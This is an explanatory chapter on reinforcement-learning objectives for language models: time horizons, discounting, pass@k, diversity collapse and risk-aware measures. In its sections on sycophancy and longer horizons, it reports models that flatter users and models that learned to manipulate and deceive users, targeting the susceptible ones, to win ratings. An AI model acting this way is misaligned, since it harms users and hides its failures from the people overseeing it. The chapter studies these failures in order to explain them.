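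In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through four stages of mathematics training, with answer limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens (K means thousand). At the start of the 8K stage, about 30 per cent of answers exceeded the limit, and filtering them out gave a notable benefit. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had gone by 24K. At 32K, the model did better when cut-off answers received a negative reward.

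| Test | Filtered, tested at 32K | Penalised, tested at 32K | Filtered, tested at 64K | Penalised, tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The researchers put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so the 1.2-point gap on that test is weak evidence by itself. But all eight comparisons point in the same direction, and the gap on the newer programming test is larger. The evidence is less consistent at short lengths, since the developers of another model, Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit from filtering at 8K.

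### One model, many values

The last two columns also show that the same weights have a higher policy value at a longer horizon. The penalised model scores 71.4 on AIME 2024 with 32K tokens and 73.0 with 64K. With one reward at the end, the policy value at horizon H is the probability that the model has finished correctly by token H. If the model doesn't know the limit, this probability cannot fall as H grows.

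Two such curves can cross. Suppose model A solves 60 per cent of problems, always within 2,000 tokens. Model B solves 30 per cent within 2,000 tokens, 55 per cent within 8,000 and 80 per cent within 32,000. A is better at the first two limits and B at the third, so which model is better depends on the token limit. The ranking reverses here with the usual single reward, whereas the earlier example of the careful and quick policies needed a reward at every token.

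The effect can be very large for agents. In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a research agent that rewrites a running report after each turn and discards the rest of its history, so that long runs don't fill up its context. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, its accuracy rose from 5.5 per cent with at most 2 turns to 50.1 per cent with at most 2,048. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5 and 42.5.) Most of the gain came between 16 and 128 turns. With two turns, the agent is about level with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scored 6.1 per cent on the full test without any tools. Even with a limit of 2,048 turns, the agent used only 80 on average, so the limit is a poor guide to how much compute a typical run uses.

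Raising the value at one horizon can also lower it at another. In the first stage of the AceReason training, which had an 8K-token limit, answers shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 at a 32K limit fell from 48.4 to 44.6 per cent. But the stage seems to have helped later training. After the next stage, at 16K, the model reached 56.7 per cent, while a model that had skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason compactly under the tight limit, and that this helped once the limit was raised.

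### How large a budget training needs

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, try to predict which horizon makes training most efficient. Let T be the number of tokens a model needs, before training, to reach its first correct solution to a problem. The relative budget is

ξ = H / E[T]

If a solution takes 4,000 tokens on average, a limit of 2,000 gives ξ = 0.5 and a limit of 8,000 gives ξ = 2.

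The paper's main illustration models a solution as a series of insights, each equally likely to arrive at any token. For a problem that needs five insights, the probability of solving it in time rises steeply around ξ = 1.

| Relative budget ξ | Probability of a solution within the budget |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 97% |

When the budget is far below the average solution time, nearly every attempt fails and the model has almost no successes to learn from. In theory, the number of samples needed for a reliable improvement then scales as the success probability to the power −3/2, so a drop in that probability from 56 to 1 per cent multiplies the number by about 400. When the budget is far above the average solution time, nearly every attempt succeeds and the returns differ little, so each round of training improves the model less. Learning is most efficient between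 these extremes. If training makes the model faster, the same budget H becomes larger relative to the average solution time.

In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the variance of the return was negligible below ξ = 0.8 and levelled off between 1.5 and 1.8. Wachi and colleagues then trained two models with GRPO under various token limits. Accuracy after training was close to zero at small relative budgets, rose sharply near 1 and improved little beyond about 1.5.

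Two restrictions in the theory limit how literally to take these numbers. It uses the bi-level reward, which favours early solutions, and the researchers list the ordinary final reward of 1 or 0 as an open problem. It also requires T to have a finite average. Since T is infinite for a run that never succeeds, the model must eventually solve the problem with probability 1 if it keeps going. A model that sometimes gets permanently stuck on a wrong approach has an infinite average and a relative budget of zero, however large H is. The ratio is more useful as a warning against budgets shorter than a typical solution than as a formula for choosing a budget.

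### Discounting

A horizon counts every reward up to step H in full and nothing after it. A discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, reduces rewards gradually:

J<sub>γ</sub>(π) = E [ r(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + γ r(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) + … + γ<sup>H−1</sup> r(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>) ]

With a discount factor γ of 0.9999, a reward at token 2,000 keeps about 82 per cent of its worth, and one at token 10,000 keeps about 37 per cent. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time after 10,000 tokens has a value of 0.33, while one that is right half the time after 2,000 tokens has a value of 0.41. The more accurate model ranks higher only if γ is above roughly 0.99993, so a change in the fifth decimal place of γ can reverse the ranking.

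Ayoub and colleagues show why a discount very close to 1 should be harmless. If p is the success probability and L the average length of correct answers, then for γ near 1

J<sub>γ</sub> ≈ p × ( 1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1) )

As γ approaches 1, the second factor also approaches 1, and accuracy matters more than length. The paper proves that a policy that remains optimal for every γ close enough to 1 has the highest accuracy in its class and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. How close γ must be depends on the problems and the model, so the researchers searched for the strongest discount that didn't lower accuracy during training.

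They discounted only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response had lowered the GSM8K score by half a point to one point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. With the narrower discount, answers became shorter and accuracy hardly changed.

| Test and model | Accuracy without and with discount | Mean tokens without and with discount |
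|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 → 91.07 | 218 → 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87 → 81.07 | 125 → 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 → 64.55 | 491 → 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48 → 24.75 | 328 → 258 |

Accuracy is equal partly because Ayoub and colleagues kept only discounts that had matched the undiscounted model in training. The test results show that the match carries over to new problems. In a separate series with a smaller model, stronger discounts kept shortening the answers and eventually reduced accuracy.

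Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found that discounting reduced performance much more on agent tasks. They used AppWorld, where a request may involve several simulated applications and automatic checks determine whether the agent has fulfilled it. ProCredit runs the checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that passes. The researchers trained models of three sizes with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn and without discounting. Removing the discount raised the completion rate by about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 10 points for the 9-billion one and 13 points for the 35-billion one. The larger models' results with discounting varied considerably, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points across three repetitions.

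The mechanism is what they call a length tax. With γ = 0.95, inserting one extra turn lowers the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards by 5 per cent, whether the turn was wasted or necessary. Among groups of attempts that had all succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit more than 90 per cent of the time. The same attempts scored without a discount gave that figure in 5 to 16 per cent of groups. The models duly learned to take fewer turns, and lost accuracy on tasks that needed them. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model:

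| Difficulty | Turns, no discount | Completed, no discount | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 95.2% | 14.0 | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 78.7% | 18.0 | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 19.4% | 24.1 | 9.8% |

This model lost more than six points on the easy tasks, although Ma and colleagues describe those tasks as nearly unaffected. Their description is true of their smallest model.

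These results are compatible with the theorem. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers tuned the discount until it did no harm, and the reasoning evidently contained text that the models didn't need. The agent experiments used a fixed discount of 0.95, a default from other work, on tasks where many of the turns are necessary. At that rate, a reward 30 turns away keeps only 21 per cent of its value. The results for IterResearch fall between these two cases. Its discount cut the average run from 19.1 turns to 18.0, and average accuracy over six tests was 49.1 per cent with the discount and 48.3 without. On BrowseComp, where long searches matter most, accuracy was one point lower with the discount.

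### After the last counted step

Time limits and discounts concern rewards that a program could have counted. It is harder to account for what happens to people after they read the answer. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether a camera is waterproof, and the product page doesn't say. If the assistant guesses "Yes", the customer would rate the answer five stars right away, but one star after taking the camera swimming and finding out it isn't waterproof. If the assistant says "The page doesn't say, so ask the seller", the customer would rate the answer three stars right away and four later. If the only reward is the rating at the end of the chat, the guess gets the higher policy value.

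Someone who rates a reply immediately is forecasting how things will turn out. The person's rating stands in for later reward, as the critic's estimate V̂ does at a time limit, but the reply being rated also influences the forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They trained assistants to advise customers, with a language model playing the customer and giving the feedback. When the feedback came right after the conversation, ratings rose during training while the customers' real benefit from their purchases fell.

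Their alternative delays the rating. A simulation first plays out what follows, including what the customer buys and whether the product meets their need, and the evaluator scores only after seeing the outcome. Assistants trained this way served customers better in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and also did better with human participants. The paper argues that the method can work even when the assistant's own world model generates the outcomes, because the evaluator no longer relies on expectations that the assistant has just shaped. The tested outcomes, such as a missing feature, were simple, quick to arrive and easy to recognise. The effects of bad career advice may take years to show, and simulating them would be far less reliable.

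Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) lengthen the horizon in a different way in *CollabLLM*. They note that most training scores each reply by itself, which discourages clarifying questions. A question produces no result this turn, even if it saves the user from three wrong drafts later. CollabLLM instead simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply, using a language model to play a user with a particular goal. It scores the simulated conversations for the quality of the final result, the user's effort and how engaging the exchange was. The average score is a Monte Carlo estimate of the reply's action value over the next few turns.

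On document writing, programming and mathematics, the method improved task performance by an average of 18.5 per cent over the baselines, and language models acting as judges rated its interactivity 46.3 per cent higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and users spent 10.4 per cent less time. The human study matters most here because the training and the automatic tests both used language models to stand in for people, but it still measures only the session itself.

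### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

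A second account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is a reward with a horizon of one reply, so it reflects how agreeable the reply was but not what the user did next.

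The checks before release had much the same weakness. Offline test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good results. Asking people what they like in the moment can't correct a reward that was also based on what people liked in the moment. OpenAI changed several things in the same update and said that they may have caused the problem in combination, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs data contributed.

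Later experiments measured the harm more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments recorded intentions shortly after the conversation, so they don't show how the conflicts ended.

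### What a longer horizon costs

Because participants were willing to come back to the sycophantic model, counting more steps may not solve the problem. If a developer extended the horizon to a month and rewarded every return visit, that model might score even higher.

More steps also make it harder to estimate how much each reply contributed to the total reward, so a developer needs many conversations to see the effect of one change in a model's replies. Simulated users make it practical to collect that many, but the policy value then measures reward in simulated conversations, and the model may learn to exploit differences between simulated and real people.

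The more serious objection is that a long horizon gives a model time to change the user. Suppose a user approves of 60 per cent of the replies from an honest policy. A second policy flatters the user for two turns. The user approves of only half of those replies, but afterwards approves of 90 per cent of whatever the policy writes.

| Horizon in turns | Expected approvals, honest policy | Expected approvals, flattering policy |
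|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

With a horizon of two turns, the flattery doesn't increase total reward. With three or more it does, and the advantage grows with every further turn. A clarifying question also reduces reward now and increases it later, so maximising the total favours both.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely change an average over all users. Adding safety data or using another model to filter the training conversations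 helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

How well policy value measures quality therefore depends heavily on what the later rewards measure. The first nine turns can influence the user's approval at turn ten, but they can't change whether the camera survived the water. This is a reason to prefer hindsight feedback about outcomes to a longer sum of approvals. When a user comes to talk through a quarrel, though, there may be no such fact to check. The conversation partly shapes what the user wants by the end, so someone has to decide whether to score the model by the user's wishes before the conversation or after it.

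## What an average over outputs cannot show

Suppose one policy always earns a return of 0.7, while another earns 1 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 with probability 0.2. Both have a policy value of 0.7, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If −0.5 stands for a coding agent deleting files the customer needed, someone with a single job will probably want the first policy. Someone who gives the second policy ten jobs has an 89 per cent chance of at least one such loss. Averaging more samples doesn't help tell the policies apart, because both estimated means approach 0.7.

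### Measures that give bad cases more weight

One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the return's variance from the policy value. Another is to use the tail average, or conditional value at risk, which is the mean return over the worst share α of runs, for example the worst 20 per cent. The table adds a third policy that always earns 0.6.

| Measure | Always 0.7 | 1 or −0.5 | Always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
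| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the worst 40% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.60 |

If only the last two policies were available, a developer who used any of the cautious measures would pick the one that always earns 0.6, even though its policy value is 0.1 lower.

The tail average has a formula that looks much like the ordinary one:

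tail average = the maximum over t of ( t − E [ max(t − R, 0) ] / α )

Here R is the return and t is a threshold. For a fixed t, this expression is the expected value of a score that penalises returns below t. But the best t depends on the policy, so no fixed score gives the tail average for every policy. The tail average also takes many runs to estimate well. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, the estimate is the average of the 50 worst returns, and the other 950 runs only help identify those 50.

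The worst return a policy can produce is a stricter measure, but it is useless for ranking language models. At ordinary sampling settings, every token has a nonzero probability, so any model can produce any text, and the worst possible return is the same for all models.

When the only reward is a verifier's 0 or 1, the variance and tail averages of the reward add no information to the policy value, because all of them depend only on the share of outputs that score 1. Two policies with equal values may still differ in which prompts they get right and which correct answers they give.

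### Many policies with a perfect score

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the first of these differences a degeneracy. A model that always repeats one correct answer has the same policy value, 1, as a model that gives a hundred different correct answers. Every mixture of correct answers has the same expected reward, so expected reward does not favor one mixture over another in training.

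The KL penalty does choose between them. For one prompt, with the whole answer y as the action, the penalised objective J<sub>β</sub>(π) is E<sub>y∼π</sub> [ r(y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub> ). To find the policy that maximises it, define

p<sub>β</sub>(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log p<sub>β</sub>(y) − β log π<sub>ref</sub>(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with π<sub>ref</sub> and leaves

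J<sub>β</sub>(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ p<sub>β</sub> )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals p<sub>β</sub>, so p<sub>β</sub> is the unique maximiser.

When rewards are 0 or 1, p<sub>β</sub> multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and the probability of every wrong answer by a smaller one. Dymetman illustrates this with a prompt that has five possible answers, the first three of them correct.

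| Policy | y<sub>1</sub> | y<sub>2</sub> | y<sub>3</sub> | y<sub>4</sub> (wrong) | y<sub>5</sub> (wrong) | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Maximiser, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Maximiser, β = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

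The limit as β approaches 0 is the reference model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. One could sample from it by running the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. Of all policies that are always correct, it has the smallest divergence from the reference. It also keeps the reference model's variety, since y<sub>2</sub> is still 2.2 times as likely as y<sub>1</sub>. Many developers of reasoning models instead set β to exactly 0, and the objective then again scores all perfect policies equally.

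### Why training can collapse onto a few answers

A network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Memorising one correct answer is easy, because the network only has to make one token very likely at each position. To reproduce the right proportions among all correct answers, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers branch. Dymetman cites proofs that some filtered models cannot be represented by any standard language model.

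What happens then depends on β. For any two policies, the difference in J<sub>β</sub> is the difference in success probability minus β times the difference in divergence from the reference. As β shrinks, a small gain in success probability outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman compares the filtered model with three other policies for the five-answer prompt. One always writes y<sub>1</sub>. Another is 93 per cent filtered model and 7 per cent wrong answers. The last puts 88 per cent of its probability on y<sub>3</sub> and is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Their penalised values work out as follows:

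| Policy | Policy value | J<sub>β</sub>, β = 0.1 | J<sub>β</sub>, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Always y<sub>1</sub> | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Near the filtered model, 7% wrong | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Mostly y<sub>3</sub>, 2% wrong | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The filtered model is best in both columns. If the network can't represent it, the best remaining policy at β = 0.1 is the one that nearly matches it. At β = 0.01, the best remaining policy always writes y<sub>1</sub>, the correct answer with the lowest probability under the reference model.

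Dymetman also trained a tiny model in which this can be computed exactly. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer is correct if the first token equals the last, which makes nine of the 27 answers correct. But the third token can depend only on the second. Training put 97 per cent of the probability on the three answers that repeat one token throughout at β = 0.2, and on a single answer at β = 0.1. This is a toy model, and Dymetman presents collapse in real models as a qualitative prediction. Collapse at small β also occurred when the toy model could represent the filtered model, because training failed to reach it. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β made that failure much less likely.

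### Several attempts at each prompt

Repeating one correct answer does no harm on the prompt where it is correct. The trouble is that one set of weights answers every prompt, so a habit that training strengthens on common problems can crowd out an approach that rarer problems need. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct:

pass@k = E<sub>x∼ρ</sub> [ 1 − (1 − p(x))<sup>k</sup> ]

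With k = 1, pass@k is the policy value. With larger k, two models with the same policy value can have very different pass@k. A model that solves every prompt with probability 0.5 has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.999. A model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 0.5, and its pass@1,000 is also 0.5. For a given policy value, pass@k is highest when all prompts have the same success probability.

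To estimate pass@k, a tester samples n answers, finds that c of them are correct, and computes the share of all groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

Yang (2026) gives an example with two AIME problems in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Before reinforcement learning, a model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. The average success rate on the pair rose from 11 to 41 per cent, while the number of problems solved at least once fell from two to one.

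### Base models ahead at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made pass@k central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. It compared base models with versions of the same models trained against a verifier, using tests of mathematics, programming and problems with images. The base models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

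In a separate experiment that followed one model through training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

To check whether the base model was just guessing the final number over hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions outperformed its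 base model at every k.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theorem that would make such a trade-off unavoidable. In Liu's model, a policy picks one of several solution strategies at random, and some prompts can be solved by only one of them. For example, a common strategy might solve 70 per cent of prompts and a rarer one the other 30 per cent.

| How often the policy uses the common method | pass@1 | pass@10 |
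|---|---|---|
| 50% of attempts | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 90% of attempts | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 100% of attempts | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Liu proves that when raising the policy value requires using one strategy more and another less, and some prompts depend on the second strategy, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success probability of some prompt. The base model overtakes the trained model in pass@k at large k only if success probability also falls on the hardest prompts. The theorem does not hold if a strategy that works on nearly all prompts can replace a specialised one without lowering the success probability of any prompt.

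Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But Liu seems to assume much of this conclusion by treating each strategy's success rate on each prompt as fixed. Under this assumption, training can change how often the policy uses a strategy but can't improve a strategy or produce a new one. Whether real training works this way is an empirical question.

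### How often the curves really cross

Yang tested whether the published crossovers could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k don't settle whether two curves cross. Yang instead considered all values of k together on the same prompts, and required evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one met the standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for running several tests.

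This shows that the crossing curves in the published charts were weaker evidence than they looked, but not that the other crossovers were false. For one of the models, Yang's test, with 1,000 prompts and 256 answers to each, would have detected a loss of the estimated size only about a fifth of the time.

The horizon also affected the result. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed no crossover with its base model at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 31 per cent of the base model's answers hit the limit before finishing, compared with 12 per cent of DeepScaleR's. Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

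| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 | Lead over base at k = 128 | Clear crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

Some models do show the loss here, but it is about 2 points, far less than the 9 on Minerva. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four variants of GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 answers per problem. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 answers and stayed behind, while a version trained by imitation was ahead throughout.

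Yang traces the losses to a small minority of prompts. Reinforcement learning improved average performance on hard problems, but on 2 or 3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. Giving it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help. This resembles Dymetman's collapse, except that the repeated answer is wrong.

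### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model has gained no new abilities. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so pass@256 fell.

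Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails every time in about 60 per cent of such tests, so some of the changes in both directions are due to chance. A second experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. It tended to fall when they updated the model only on problems that it already solved more often.

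The slope of pass@k explains why ordinary training neglects the first group. Raising p(x) slightly raises a prompt's pass@k at the rate

k (1 − p(x))<sup>k−1</sup>

If one answer in eight is correct, pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places, and further improvement can add almost nothing to it. The policy value still rises by the same amount as the success probability, so standard training keeps raising the success probability on problems where pass@256 is already near its maximum. In the experiment, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

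GRPO also learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, because all the rewards equal the group mean and every advantage is zero. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that a teacher can add abilities that a verifier alone does not, although this method needed far fewer teacher examples than usual.

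### Agents gain more from training

Agents can combine steps in ways that repeated single attempts can't. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search a small collection of documents. For each kind of problem, they counted how many of 100 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

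| Kind of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind, reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one compared with the base model. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five, so this is weak evidence at best. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. Both methods trained on the same 200 problems, and nine test problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning, while one was solvable only after imitation.

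Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that on four tasks, including programming and database queries, trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k grew. But when the agents were allowed few turns, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the base models did better.

Their explanation concerns something else the average hides. They compared the next action a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version took in identical situations.

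| Situation | Trained model's action better, programming | Trained model's action better, grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Any point in a run | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after a deliberate mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |

The trained agent succeeded more often mainly because it was better at recovering from errors. During training on the programming task, the reward for complete runs rose by 0.33 while the average quality of individual steps fell by about 0.10. An agent that makes a mistake and repairs it receives the same final reward as one that makes no mistake, but the difference matters a great deal when the agent sends payments or changes a live database.

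### Training for more than the mean

The most direct way to protect pass@k is to include it in the training objective. The slope of pass@10 with respect to a prompt's success probability is 6.3 when that probability is 0.05 and 0.02 when it is 0.5, so training would concentrate on the harder prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes pass@k terms for many values of k, starting with the ordinary mean (k = 1).

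Chen and colleagues also use this slope to weight each prompt. They don't know p(x), so they average the slope over all the success probabilities that could have produced the observed results. With k = 16 and eight answers per prompt, a prompt with no correct answers gets a weight of 6, a prompt with one gets about 2, and prompts with four or more drop out of the update. Chen and colleagues also gave correct answers less weight than wrong ones, so their results don't isolate the effect of the prompt weights.

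| Test and measure | Base model | GRPO | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

Policy value fell by 1.9 points on MATH-500 and 0.9 on AIME, while pass@256 rose by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 16.6 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 16.6-point gain is five problems. Another option is to stop training early. With a related method, training for five passes through the data instead of twenty lowered pass@1 on MATH-500 from 76.5 to 74.0 and raised pass@256 from 94.4 to 96.6.

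Diversity terms change the reward or add to the objective. The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, lowered the best policy's value in the two-token problem from 1 to 0.73. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) objects that one such bonus for all prompts is a poor fit, because easy prompts benefit from less randomness while prompts at the edge of the model's ability need to keep it. Zhai and colleagues tried a more specific term for their search agent:

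new reward = old reward + 0.1 × (1 if the run retrieved a set of documents not yet seen in the batch, otherwise 0)

The new reward gives the agent credit for searching differently, even when the answer is wrong. A failed run with a new set of documents scores 0.1, so the average reward is no longer a success rate.

The usual KL penalty doesn't reliably protect variety. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. Dymetman suggests reversing the order of the distributions and minimising KL( p<sub>*</sub> ‖ π ), where p<sub>*</sub> is the filtered model. This heavily penalises a policy that makes any of the filtered model's answers very unlikely. In the three-token toy model, the policy that minimised this divergence kept much more variety than the collapsed policy but was correct only 39 per cent of the time, while the collapsed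 policy was nearly always correct. The toy model is unusually limited, so a large network may lose much less accuracy.

### When the mean is the right number

The policy value measures exactly what matters to a user who asks once, takes the answer and cares about its average score. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.01. Its pass@256 on that problem is 0.92, but a user who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones gains nothing from the other 255 attempts, because an answer picked at random is still correct only 1 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

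Even with a perfect checker, extra attempts cost money. On MATH-500, the base model needed more than two attempts per problem to match the 77.5 per cent that the GRPO-trained model reached with one.

The mean is also a useful measure for people who use a model many times, provided gains and losses add up. Over 1,000 jobs, the policy that always earns 0.7 collects 700. The policy that earns either 1 or −0.5 also averages 700, with a standard deviation of about 19. A company with that many jobs has little reason to care which policy it gets, unless a single failure can ruin it. If a customer finds a deleted file much worse than −0.5 suggests, the reward may need correcting. With a reward of −5 for a deletion, the risky policy's value falls from 0.7 to −0.2, and the mean ranks the two policies as the customer would.

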